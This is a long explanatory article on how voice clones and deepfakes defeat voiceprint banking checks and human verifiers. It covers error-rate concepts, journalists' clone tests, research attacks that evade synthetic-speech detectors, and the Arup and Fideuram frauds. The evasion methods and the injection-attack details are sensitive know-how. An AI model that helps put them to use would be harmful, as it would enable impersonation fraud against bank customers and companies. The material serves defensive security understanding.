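# How generative AI breaks authentication that relied on voices, faces and writing being hard to forge

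## Why a voice, a face or a writing style was accepted as proof of identity

Authentication is the check that someone trying to use an account is the person who holds it. For a long time, people did this by recognising each other. A bank clerk knew the customer's face, a secretary knew the director's voice on the telephone, and a colleague could often tell from two lines of a letter who had written it. Computers later took over part of the work. A bank could store a voiceprint, a numerical summary of a customer's voice, and compare it with the voice on a later call. A trait used to recognise someone in this way is called a biometric, whether it belongs to the body, like a face, or to behaviour, like a way of typing.

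People identified by their voice, face or writing style don't have to remember or carry anything, and a voice check needs only a microphone. These traits were also hard enough to fake that they were accepted as proof of identity. Generative AI, software that produces new text, sound and images on request, has made faking them easier. It can make deepfakes, which are audio, images or video of a real person saying or doing something they never did. One kind of deepfake is a voice clone, synthetic speech that imitates a particular person.

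### Three questions that look alike

When a customer opens an account, the bank has to find out who they are, a process called identity proofing. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divide this process into three parts. Resolution singles out one real person in the population that the service covers, validation confirms that the documents are genuine and accurate, and verification confirms that they belong to the applicant.

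When the customer comes back a month later, the bank needs to know only whether she is the same person as before. This check is authentication, the subject of a companion volume. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) describes it as providing only "reasonable risk-based assurance" that today's visitor is the previous one. Authentication can succeed even when the person's real identity is unknown or wrong. A discussion forum can authenticate a user for ten years without learning her name. A bank that once accepts a forged selfie alongside a stolen passport will then authenticate the fraudster correctly at every visit, because the fraudster is the returning customer.

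Online services also face the question of whether each account belongs to a real and unique human. Open platforms tend to assume that it does, as *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) points out, but this assumption fails in a Sybil attack, where one party poses as many users. Proof of personhood is evidence that a user is a real and unique human, and it need not include a name. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a digital credential that an issuer gives to each person at most once and that the holder can use without revealing their identity.

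These questions are easy to confuse because one photograph of a face can serve all three. A system can compare it with the picture in a passport (identity proofing), with the picture on file for the account (authentication), or with every face in the database to see whether the person has already signed up. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of an industry body that certifies login technology, mention this last use as a duplicate enrolment check. A forger who wants to pass as someone else needs a close match in the first two comparisons, while a person who wants a second account needs the third to find no match.

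### Something known, held or inherent

Textbooks group the evidence used for authentication into three factors: something the user knows, such as a password; something the user has, such as a phone or security key; and something the user is, such as a face or voice. Multi-factor authentication requires at least two of these, so a thief who learns the password would still need a second factor, such as the phone.

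Unlike the other factors, the inherent factor is not a secret. Well before voice cloning, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (1999) pointed out in *Biometrics* that people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch and that anyone nearby can observe an iris. A customer can replace a leaked password but not a leaked thumbprint. Some systems store the trait in a scrambled form that the operator can cancel and reissue, but this protects only the stored copy, not the voice that the customer goes on using in public.

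*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) shows how public a voice can be. Tang and Groh took speech by 100 public figures from interviews and podcasts on YouTube and cloned the voices with a commercial text-to-speech service. Their recordings averaged under twelve seconds.

Biometrics were never secret, so their security depended on how hard they were to imitate. Schneier (2009), in *Tigers Use Scent, Birds Use Calls*, listed this difficulty as their main strength. Some people can mimic voices and make-up artists can change faces, he wrote, "but these are specialised skills." The protection was never complete. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) dates the first documented attack on a voice system to the 1990s, when researchers played it a recording. But a recording can only repeat what the person once said, so it cannot answer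 a bank clerk's question or order a payment to a new supplier. A cloned voice can do both, and the survey puts the amount of speech needed to impersonate someone at seconds, down from hours.

Forging a voice has also become cheaper. In January 2024, a telephone message in a clone of President Biden's voice told Democratic voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician made the audio for $150, using a service that sells instant cloning from $5 a month. More generally, according to *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), a voice match, a plausible document or a consistent persona used to be "high-friction proof", but can now be produced with little effort.

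### How a system decides that two samples match

When a customer enrols in her bank's voice system, it records a sample of her speech, and a neural network turns the sample into a list of numbers called a voiceprint. On a later call, the network does the same with a new sample, and the system compares the two lists. TitaNet, one such network, produces 192 numbers for each clip. The usual similarity score treats the two lists as arrows in 192-dimensional space and is the cosine of the angle between them. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the arrows point the same way. Training moves the arrows for the same speaker's clips closer together and those for different speakers further apart.

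Two samples from one person never give quite the same numbers, because a cold or a cheap microphone changes them. Different people can also have fairly similar numbers. When Barrington and colleagues used TitaNet to find the most similar other voice for each of 220 speakers, the pairs scored 0.6 on average. Since voices match by degree, unlike passwords, somebody has to choose a threshold. The system accepts a caller who scores at or above it and rejects everyone else.

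The system can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of impostor attempts that it accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects.

Invented scores from 0 to 100 illustrate how the two are related. Suppose the customer calls ten times and scores 58, 66, 72, 76, 79, 81, 84, 86, 88 and 91. Ten strangers then call, claiming to be her but speaking in their ordinary voices, and score 12, 19, 25, 31, 38, 44, 49, 55, 63 and 71.

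| Threshold | False match rate (strangers accepted) | False non-match rate (customer rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 65 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 75 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. To reduce both, the bank would need a better network or cleaner audio. Researchers often compare systems by their equal error rate, the value at which the two rates match, which here is 10% at a threshold of 65. Real systems do far better than this invented one. The best four networks that Tang and Groh tested had equal error rates below 2%. Operators usually set the threshold high because a customer who fails can try again or use another method, whereas an impostor who gets in may empty the account.

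### What a false match rate leaves out

The strangers in the example did not try to sound like the customer. Testers call such people zero-effort impostors. The Encyclopedia of Biometrics entry *Zero-Effort Forgery* explains the idea with signatures. The impostor writes his own signature, as he would for his own account, and the system compares it with somebody else's. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *False Match Rate (FMR)* includes this condition. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, call the zero-effort impostor "the weakest adversary".

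Suppose ten clones of the customer's voice now call the same invented bank and score 62, 70, 74, 78, 80, 82, 83, 85, 87 and 90. At a threshold of 75, the false match rate is still zero, but seven of the ten clones get in. Raising the threshold to 91 would keep out all ten, but the bank would also reject the real customer on nine of her ten calls. A system's bypass rate is the share of deliberate forgeries it accepts as the target person. It is separate from the false match rate, and testing with honest strangers does not measure it.

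A false match rate measured with people who are not trying to impersonate anyone does not measure how often deliberate impostors succeed. A rate of one in 10,000 was still a fair guide to risk while hardly anyone could offer the system a better imitation than their own voice or face. The difficulty of imitation kept forgers out, but the error rates did not account for it, so the published figures stayed the same when imitation became much easier.

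People who test biometrics already knew this. Researchers on handwritten signatures have long distinguished two kinds of forgery. *Graph-Based Offline Signature Verification* (2019) uses both random forgeries, which are other people's signatures, and skilled forgeries, where the forger has seen the target's signature and usually had time to practise. The FIDO Alliance's rules include a note that the comparisons testers used to call "impostor trials" do not accurately model a system facing impostors. Temoshok and colleagues give as one reason for limiting biometrics that the false match rate does not account for active impersonation. They say a system must falsely match no more than one zero-effort impostor in 10,000, while testing should demonstrate an acceptance rate below 7% for forgeries shown to the sensor, a ceiling 700 times as high.

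Even an attacker who knows nothing about the target can sometimes get through more often than the zero-effort false match rate predicts. Paik and Hwang built synthetic faces that each resemble many people, and within 30 login attempts these got through up to 9.5 times as often as that rate predicts. Cloning a known person's voice is more direct, and the attacker starts with much better material, a sample of the target's own voice.

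### When the verifier is a colleague

The verifier, the party that decides whether to accept a claimed identity, is often a person. A finance clerk who takes a call from the managing director does much the same as the bank's software. She hears the caller's voice, compares it with her memory of the director's and decides whether it is close enough. But she has no fixed threshold, and nobody has measured her error rates.

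Researchers have tested how well people can tell whether two recordings are of the same speaker. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 listeners. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of genuine pairs, 83% of pairs in which one clip was a clone, and 11% of pairs from two similar-sounding strangers. In Tang and Groh's study of 1,290 listeners, 69% of responses to two real recordings of the same person identified a single speaker, compared with 59% when a clone replaced one of them and 26% for different speakers of similar background, age and gender. The rate for genuine pairs was probably lower in this study because the recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts; it rose to 91% for two segments of a single recording. In both studies, the rate of "same" answers for clones was much closer to the rate for genuine pairs than to the rate for strangers.

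Most of those listeners did not know the voices, while a clerk may have heard her director every week for years. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone that fools strangers might be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments used only unfamiliar voices.

A low false match rate can also hide weakness to deliberate forgery when people do the verifying, and not only with voices. Some proposals for encrypted messaging apps would have users confirm a contact by looking at the contact's social media profiles. *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Alatawi, Rahaman and Saxena, 2026) tested this with 30 technically skilled participants. The participants accepted clearly mismatched profiles only 2% of the time, but they accepted fake profiles with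 details copied from the real ones 93% of the time, almost as often as genuine ones (96%). The sample is small, and the true figure for copied profiles could be anywhere from 78% to 99%. The researchers argue that showing users more details of the same kind would not help, since a forger can copy those too. Users need either something the forger cannot reproduce or something they already knew about the contact.

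### Two ways to deliver a forgery

A forger also has to get the fake to the verifier. In a presentation attack, he shows it to the real sensor, for example by holding a printed photograph in front of a phone's camera. In an injection attack, he bypasses the sensor and feeds the fake into the data stream, for example by making an app read a prepared video file instead of the live camera feed. Schneier described this problem in 2009 using the example of a fingerprint login over the internet. The check is worth much less if the service cannot tell whether a print came from a reader or a stored file.

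Spoofing a sensor and injecting fake data past it call for different defences. A liveness check is meant to show that a living person is in front of the sensor at that moment. It may look for the flatness of paper or the glare of a screen, but an injected video has neither. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* treats resistance to spoofing and resistance to injected data as separate requirements for phones. The distinction is less clear on an ordinary telephone call, because the bank does not control the caller's microphone.

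### The ten cases and the evidence for them

Each of the next ten cases involves a signal that verifiers trusted because it was hard to fake, or an attempt to do without one. Five concern checks: bank phone lines, calls and messages from supposed executives, selfies for opening accounts, liveness tests on live video, and email filters that learn a writing style. Three are rules, from a US technical standard to a British law on who bears the loss. The last two are schemes for proving that an online user is a unique person.

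A fraud counts as documented here if a court, the police or the victim has confirmed it. Companies that sell detection software publish counts of attempted deepfakes, but these cover whatever their own products flagged, and the companies have an interest in large numbers. A demonstration by a researcher or journalist proves that someone can fool a system, but not that a criminal has done so. A mention in the literature isn't enough either. Kamel and colleagues list a 2019 fraud in which a cloned voice of a German chief executive persuaded a British energy executive to transfer €220,000. This counts as a documented AI fraud only if someone establishes both that the money was transferred and that the voice was synthetic. A victim who kept no recording of the call can usually confirm only the loss.

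## Bank phone lines that accept a voice as a password

For decades, customers who phoned their bank had to prove who they were by reciting details such as a password or two digits of a security number. Customers forgot these details and criminals learned them. Around 2013, banks began to offer an alternative, software that compares the caller's voice with a stored voiceprint.

Much of the appeal of voice recognition was speed. When Barclays extended it to all its telephone customers, callers who had forgotten their passwords took an average of two minutes to pass the other checks, Shepherd reports in *Barclays replaces passwords with voice authentication for telephone banking*. The Australian Taxation Office cut its average enquiry by 48 seconds with the same kind of technology, according to Biometric Update. Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments service, verified voices on 56,000 calls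 each working day in 2021–22, according to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*. If it also saved 48 seconds per call, it would have saved almost 750 hours a day.

Banks also expected voice authentication to reduce fraud. Criminals could steal or guess personal information, HSBC UK (2021) said, but "they can't replicate someone's voice". By then 2.8 million active customers used its system, which the bank credited with identifying more than 43,000 fraudulent calls. When it announced the technology, HSBC had also cited a YouGov survey in which 37% of customers considered traditional passwords outdated, according to Fortune (2016).

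The early problem was that the software turned away genuine customers. Brodie (2016) reported in *First Direct customers locked out of their bank accounts* that, within weeks of the software's launch, First Direct was failing to recognise some account holders. The bank, a telephone and online bank owned by HSBC, told some of them to visit a branch.

### Enrolment and the choice of phrase

Enrolment ties one voice to one account. According to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, a Centrelink caller enters her customer number and repeats "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times. If she has no PIN, a staff member then confirms her identity before finalising the voiceprint. On her next call she enters the number and says the phrase once. The system uses the number to fetch her voiceprint, so it doesn't have to search through those of millions of customers.

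AIB (NI)'s *What is Voice ID?* calls the result of the comparison a "confidence score". A caller who scores below the threshold can usually authenticate another way. HSBC in Hong Kong, for instance, allowed two attempts per call before asking for a PIN.

A fixed phrase makes the comparison easier because the customer says the same words each time, and a few seconds of speech are enough. Lloyds uses "My voice is my password" and needs at least three strong recordings of it. But the phrase is widely known, and a thief who records the customer saying it can play the recording back. Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* tells customers that the bank will never ring them and ask them to repeat the phrase.

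Other systems recognise callers from ordinary conversation with staff, without a set phrase. The Australian Taxation Office has used a set phrase in its app and ordinary conversation in its call centre, according to Biometric Update. A system can also ask for a new random phrase each time and check the words with transcription software. Kassis and Hengartner's *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* rates unscripted speech and random phrases as more secure than a fixed phrase, since an old recording is unlikely to contain the right words.

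Voice clones remove most of that advantage. The attacker still has to keep up a conversation with a person who may notice odd pauses. But all these systems check whether the speech resembles the customer's, and a good clone does. Ulster Bank's *Voice ID* tells customers that "nobody can copy your voiceprint". That may be true of the stored numbers, but an attacker needs only speech from which the bank's software will compute similar ones.

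### Journalists try it on their own accounts

In February 2023, Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice, got into his own Lloyds account with a clone of his voice. He had recorded about five minutes of himself reading from European data protection law and given the recording to a free cloning service. Lloyds' system rejected the clone several times, then accepted it after he made some adjustments. The phone line also asked for his date of birth, which for many people is easy to find. Cox could then access his balances and a list of recent transactions and transfers.

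Lloyds replied that Voice ID was optional and more secure than asking customers for things they know. It said it was deploying countermeasures against synthetic voices, but had not seen anyone use one to defraud its customers.

A journalist at Guardian Australia repeated the experiment on Centrelink later that year and got into his own account using four minutes of audio, a free tool and his customer reference number. That number is not public, but it appears in Centrelink's letters. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* raised the question of how many attempts he had needed, which bears on how reliable the attack was. Cyber Daily reported that 3.8 million people had used the voiceprint service for Centrelink and over 7.1 million for the tax office.

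Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, stood by the system. It said on its website at the time that the software could detect someone impersonating the customer or using a recording. The page still included that claim after an update on 9 November 2026.

The BBC's test in 2024 came closer to what a stranger could do, because the audio was already public. An expert cloned the voice of the presenter Shari Vahl from a radio interview. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl recounts ringing Santander and Halifax and playing the clone saying "my voice is my password". Both banks let her through, and with Santander she got as far as being asked the reason for her call. She first used studio loudspeakers, but a later call from her kitchen table worked with an ordinary iPad. She was ringing from her registered phone number, so a criminal would have needed her unlocked phone.

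Santander said it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID, and that voice ID was one of several checks, which varied with the customer's request. Halifax gave almost the same answer that Lloyds had given Cox. Halifax and Lloyds belong to the same group, so the countermeasures Lloyds mentioned in 2023 either did not cover Halifax's line or did not stop this clone.

These tests don't give a success rate, because a journalist whose clone fails has no story to publish. Cox's failures are known only because he eventually succeeded. The callers also knew all their own account details. But the tests show, as laboratory tests can't, that systems then protecting real accounts accepted synthetic speech despite whatever defences their operators had switched on.

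### Where the figure of 99% comes from

Suppliers of voice recognition have added programs that detect whether a person or a machine produced a voice sample. In 2023 the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* announced an attack that could get past these detectors with "up to a 99% success rate after only six tries". The computer scientists Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner developed the attack, which removes traces that detectors rely on from cloned speech while keeping the voice and the words recognisable.

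Before any alteration, the five voiceprint systems in the study accepted the clones between 60% and almost 100% of the time, but only 2% to 4% of the same clones got past any given detector. After the alteration, between 12% and 66% got past, depending on the detector.

Kassis and Hengartner combined each of 14 detectors with each of the five voiceprint systems and added a transcription check. Within six tries, their attack succeeded 99% of the time against the weakest of these 70 combinations and just under 10% of the time against the strongest.

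Rather than making six tries, the researchers measured how often a single sample got through and calculated the success rate for six from that. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in six is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶. The value of *p* was about 0.57 for the weakest combination, which gives 99%, and less than 0.02 for the strongest.

Assuming that each attempt is independent is generous to the attacker, because a system that rejects one sample from a poor voice clone will probably reject the next one too. The researchers justify the assumption by noting that an attacker could choose from many cloning methods and recordings, but the attacker would have to switch between them during the attack. Even if attempts were independent, a two-attempt limit like the one in Hong Kong would reduce the 99% success rate to 81%.

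The figures also assume good conditions for the attacker. The researchers selected the 474 test samples for quality. They assumed the attacker had about 15 minutes of the victim's speech and could feed audio straight into a banking app, which is called an injection attack. Ordinary phone lines lose some of the sound. Over the phone, 6% of altered clones got past the best detector, compared with 12% through the app, though weaker detectors still let through 22% to 57%.

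One of the voiceprint systems was a commercial product, Amazon Connect Voice ID. The university said the success rate against it was 10% for a single four-second attack and over 40% in less than thirty seconds. Amazon added a detector after the researchers reported their findings, but the researchers did not test it.

### A thousand strangers and a thousand clones

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested the voiceprint comparison on its own. Two of the researchers work at WeBank, a Chinese online bank. The team used recordings of 50 Mandarin speakers, 25 men and 25 women, from a public speech collection. They trained three freely available cloning systems on 20 minutes of each person's speech, and each system produced 20 minutes of fake speech per person. Two of the systems turn text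 into speech, and the third, RVC, converts one speaker's voice into another's.

The researchers set their voiceprint system's threshold so that it would falsely accept 0.01% of ordinary impostors, or one in 10,000. They then measured how often each kind of clone bypassed the system.

| Who is calling | Average similarity to the real speaker | Share accepted | Expected acceptances in 1,000 attempts |
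|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger using his own voice | not given | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Clone made with RVC | 0.558 | 43.1% | 431 |
| Clone made with GPT-SoVITS | 0.598 | 56.2% | 562 |
| Clone made with Bert-VITS2 | 0.679 | 82.7% | 827 |

In a test with 1,000 strangers, this system would most likely accept none of them, but it would accept between 431 and 827 of 1,000 voice clones.

Raising the similarity threshold would not help much. Hong and colleagues put the typical similarity between two genuine recordings of one person at 0.6 to 0.8, and the best clones, made with Bert-VITS2, averaged 0.679. If the clones' scores spread fairly evenly around their averages, the acceptance rates imply a threshold between 0.56 and 0.60. Raising it to 0.68 would still admit about half the Bert-VITS2 clones, and the bank would start rejecting many real customers.

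The abstract describes the clones as bypassing "commercial speaker verification systems", but according to the methods section, the researchers trained the system themselves, using a published network design called ECAPA-TDNN and a public dataset of more than a million utterances. Their percentages are therefore not the failure rates of any bank's product, which might do better or worse. Kassis and Hengartner provide some evidence about commercial products. In their tests, 69% of unaltered clones fooled the voiceprint comparison in Amazon's system, which is well within the range that Hong and colleagues found.

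Other features of the experiment favour the attacker. The clones were not sent over a telephone line, and each was trained on 20 minutes of speech, where Cox had used five. The 0.01% is also the rate at which the researchers set the system to accept strangers, rather than a rate measured in the final test. But these reservations hardly close the gap. If real conditions cut even the lowest bypass rate by 90%, 43 clones in 1,000 would still get through.

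### Detectors that know only the fakes they have seen

The obvious remedy is to check for synthetic speech before comparing voiceprints. Hong and colleagues tested this too, using a detector that combines a large multilingual speech model with a network designed to spot synthetic audio. They trained it on real speech and on clones from their three systems. On speakers who were not in the training data, its equal error rate was 0.83%.

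The researchers then collected 326 new clips, 157 real and 169 synthetic. The synthetic ones came from eight speech generators that were not used in training. The detector's equal error rate rose to 24.84%, meaning it misclassified about a quarter of both the fakes and the real recordings.

Changing the language reduced accuracy far less. The detector trained on Mandarin had error rates of 3.48% and 4.59% on two English test sets. Background noise raised the error rate to 16.24%, but adding noise to the training data lowered it to 2.55%. Developers can't, however, train a detector on speech from a generator that doesn't exist yet. Hong and colleagues conclude that the detector had largely memorised the flaws of particular cloning methods, such as unnatural jumps in the sound wave, and newer methods don't leave the same flaws.

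The sample of new clips is small, and most came from closed products or demonstration pages, where developers may well have shown their best work. The true error rate for everyday fakes might therefore be lower. But Kamel and colleagues reached a similar view after surveying the wider literature up to March 2026. They describe detectors as largely reactive and vulnerable to attacks designed to evade them.

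When fraud is rare, a detector's false alarms can far outnumber the clones it catches. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 genuine calls and ten from clones made with an unfamiliar generator. At an error rate of 24.84%, the detector would catch seven or eight of the clones and flag nearly 25,000 genuine calls. No call centre would accept that many false alarms, so the bank would have to make the detector more lenient, which would let more clones through. Even the 0.83% error rate achieved on clones from familiar generators would mean 830 false alarms.

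### How much the other checks add

Banks say that the voice is only one check among several and that it still keeps out ordinary impostors. The second claim is probably right. Someone who has bought a stolen password but speaks in his own voice will almost certainly fail, and HSBC's 43,000 fraudulent calls suggest that many people try something similar. Cox himself thought in 2023 that most consumers were likely better off using voice recognition because synthetic voice fraud was so rare, though public figures with plenty of good audio online might be an exception.

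HSBC's count, however, covers only the calls that the bank identified as fraudulent. If a cloned voice gets through, the bank's records will show that the customer passed the check. A customer who then loses money will complain, and the bank can investigate, so Santander's and Lloyds' statements that they had seen no such fraud are some evidence against such thefts. They are weaker evidence where a caller only listens to the balance and recent payments, because the customer may never find out.

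The other checks vary in how much protection they add. Voice recognition was supposed to make details such as a date of birth or a number printed on letters less important. A registered phone is a better safeguard, provided the bank can tell that the call comes from it. Santander introduced voice and phone recognition together so that customers would no longer have to key in personal ID or security numbers, and an attacker there needs both the customer's phone and a clone of their voice.

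At Lloyds, a customer whose voice isn't recognized can answer security questions or give a password instead. This helps customers with a sore throat, but it also means a criminal needs only a cloned voice or the other information, not both. Voice recognition can still reduce fraud in such a system if a failed match alerts staff, or if customers who no longer use a password are less likely to give it away.

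Banks can make further checks after the voice check, when the caller asks for something. Santander told the BBC that its checks vary with the request. None of the three testers reported moving money, so it is unclear how well these later checks would have worked. Bank of Scotland tells customers that they can transfer money and pay bills through its automated phone service. Information alone can also help a criminal. Vahl described a woman who believed that a caller was from her bank because he knew about her transactions.

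The banks also compare voice recognition with weak alternatives. Lloyds, Halifax and Santander all said that it was more secure than "knowledge-based" methods, meaning passwords and security questions. That may be true while few criminals use cloned voices. But HSBC UK also lets customers confirm their identity through its mobile app, and a cloned voice would not help a criminal do that.

### An ombudsman's view of imitation

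The belief that a voice can't be imitated still influences official decisions. In early 2026 the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial firms and their customers, ruled on a complaint against First Direct by a customer identified as Mr N, who had failed the bank's voice check. He argued that the technology worked poorly with regional accents, that he had never consented to it, and that the bank had wrongly denied him other ways to verify his identity.

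The ombudsman rejected the complaint. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5929733* finds the bank's reliance on Voice ID fair partly because it "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". The decision is right that nobody guesses a voice, but wrong about imitation. A thief has to find out a password, whereas anyone with a recording and the right software can imitate a voice, as Cox had shown at another British bank three years earlier.

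The ombudsman's decision had other grounds besides that sentence. The ombudsman saw no evidence that accents caused failures and thought a poor line might explain this one. A member of staff had tried to verify Mr N with questions, which he declined to answer, and had offered to transfer him to a colleague before he ended the call. Nobody alleged fraud or mentioned voice cloning. The same reasoning would do more harm in a dispute over money where a customer denies making a call that passed the voice check. An ombudsman who believed voices can't be imitated would treat the match as strong evidence against her.

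### No documented theft, and many systems still in use

There appears to be no publicly documented case in which a criminal used a cloned voice to get past a bank's voiceprint system and take money. The real-world frauds that Kamel and colleagues list deceived people rather than voiceprint systems.

According to Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for*, which draws on evidence from the British consumer protection body National Trading Standards, criminals ring people with a supposed lifestyle survey to gather personal and financial details. They then clone the victims' voices and use the clones to set up unauthorised direct debits by phone. This organised crime is the nearest thing to a reported criminal attack on a voiceprint system, but the warning does not describe anyone fooling one.

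Lloyds told Cox that criminals found other methods more attractive, which could explain the lack of cases. This is plausible because criminals have to make a clone for each victim, while they can send a fraudulent text message to thousands of people. Banks also have little reason to publicise a failure, and some may not recognise one. Researchers and journalists have repeatedly demonstrated a serious weakness, but the evidence does not support any estimate of losses.

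Many institutions have kept voice matching, although a US standard banned it in 2025 and some vendors have withdrawn their products. Lloyds was still offering Voice ID on 24 November 2026, assuring customers that "only you will be able to access" account information with your voice. Centrelink was still enrolling callers that month. HSBC was inviting British customers to register in May, and it was offering the service in the United Arab Emirates in August, according to its *Voice ID FAQs*. Ulster Bank and AIB (NI) had it in July. The Australian Taxation Office was collecting voiceprints in January, according to its *Privacy notice* (2026).

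In August 2025, the year after the BBC's test, Santander was still advertising the service and telling customers that it would recognise an impersonator or a recording. In 2023, Cox named Chase, Wells Fargo and TD Bank as US banks that used voice authentication, but it is unclear whether they still do in late 2026.

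## Executives deceived by familiar voices and faces: Arup and Fideuram

Criminals with cloned voices and faces have had more documented success against people than against banks' software. A company that lets a director order a payment by telephone has an informal authentication system, in which the finance clerk who takes the call verifies the caller's identity.

Unlike a bank's threshold for accepting a voice, a clerk's changes with the situation. If a message has just told her to expect the director's call, the caller doesn't have to sound as much like him as someone who calls unexpectedly. Urgency lowers the threshold further, and so does rank, since few clerks like telling a director that they doubt his identity. A fraudster can therefore work on the clerk's expectations as well as on the forgery, as the people who defrauded Arup in 2024 and Fideuram in 2026 did.

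### Arup: the meeting that removed the doubt

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, sent in the name of the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee found it suspicious, but was then invited to a video conference in which the finance chief appeared to confirm the request. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) recounts this sequence, though it describes the victim as a financial institution. Hong Kong police said several other colleagues also seemed to be in the meeting, and that all of them were fake. The employee recognised them and stopped doubting the request.

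The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only when checking with head office. Police announced the case in February without naming the company. In May Arup confirmed that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

Baron Chan, the police superintendent who briefed reporters, believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices. According to the South China Morning Post's account of the briefing, they asked the employee to introduce themselves but did not otherwise interact. The figures on the screen gave orders, and the meeting ended abruptly. The fraudsters then continued the scam by other means, including instant messages.

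If the police were right, the employee was mostly watching a recording. Software that swaps a face in live video would let an impostor answer questions, but these fraudsters did not need it. The employee checked whether the people on the screen looked and sounded like colleagues, and they did. An unexpected question to the finance chief would have tested whether he was actually on the call.

### Fideuram: eleven transfers in three days

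Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank, and manages about €450 billion. The account of how it lost money comes partly from a Milan court and partly from journalists' unnamed sources. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) relays the court's version, from a decree ordering the seizure of some of the money.

According to the decree, the fraud began on 23 February 2026 with a WhatsApp message to Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini. The sender claimed to be Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The number was not the one Molesini had for Messina, but the tone and references were familiar. The sender said that Intesa was urgently buying a foreign bank and that the payments had to go through Fideuram to keep the deal secret.

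A second impostor posed as a real lawyer at A&O Shearman, an international law firm. He asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent him a power of attorney with the apparent signatures of Intesa's top managers. Eleven payment instructions on the firm's headed paper followed. Meanwhile, Fideuram's head of finance and treasury received his own WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief executive, who told him to expect a request from Molesini for urgent and confidential transfers. Molesini then made a request that matched this description.

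The claim that the voice was cloned comes from press reports. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said the fraudsters had used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice in a phone call to Molesini. The newspaper Corriere della Sera, which broke the story, gave the same account. *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) in il Giornale, which follows Corriere's account, adds that Molesini knew the lawyer and recognised his voice, and that emails apparently from the law firm then supplied the details of the foreign accounts. The real lawyer was unaware of the fraud.

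Neither Reuters nor il Giornale mentions a recording of the call or a technical analysis of the voice, and Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment to Reuters. The theft is well documented, but the evidence that the voice was synthetic is weaker, since a good mimic could have left Molesini with the same impression.

The decree gives the dates and amounts of the transfers. The figure for 24 February is the total minus the amounts for the other two days.

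| Date | Transfers | Amount | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | €4.98 million | A Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI |
| 24 February | 6 | about €47.6 million | Other Portuguese companies |
| 25 February | 4 | €42.57 million | A company's account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong |
| Total | 11 | €95.18 million | |

Reuters' sources say the transfers went mainly to China and Hong Kong, but on these figures 55% of the money went to Portuguese companies.

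On 25 February Banco BPI, a Portuguese bank, warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. Fideuram recovered all the money it had sent to Hong Kong. The authorities blocked another €13.1 million that was still at Banco BPI. Milan prosecutors had worked with magistrates in Lisbon to trace that money, and a Milan judge ordered its seizure in May.

Reuters and most Italian newspapers put the missing sum at about €36 million. Reuters' sources say about €53 million was recovered, which leaves some €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. The decree's figures are consistent and put the loss at €39.5 million, as does La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai*. Investigators believe the money moved quickly through foreign accounts and into cryptocurrency. British banks must refund many customers whom fraudsters trick into paying, but the customer in this case was a bank.

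Molesini resigned on 12 March, citing personal reasons. Neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation, according to Reuters' sources.

By late September 2026 Milan prosecutors had one suspect, a 48-year-old Israeli, and were still looking for the rest of the gang. Williams describes only thin evidence against him. Investigators traced the cryptocurrency to an online casino account in his name, which had been credited with at least $4,260, but they had not established whether he controlled the account. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) cautions that the name may be a false identity.

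The same prosecutors are investigating two more frauds in which banks have reported cloned voices, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026). In one, a bank manager allegedly authorised about €24 million of transactions in May, three months after the Fideuram fraud but before it became public. The other cost a smaller bank about €2 million. La Stampa identifies the victims as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. At the time of the reports, investigators had recovered part of the money in both cases and had not linked any of the three frauds.

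### Confirmation from the same source

Both victims looked for confirmation, and the fraudsters supplied it. At Arup, the message gave the employee a reason to expect the meeting, and the meeting then made the message seem genuine. The other faces in the meeting also helped the deception, because a person who doubts one colleague's image may be reassured when several others seem to find nothing odd about him.

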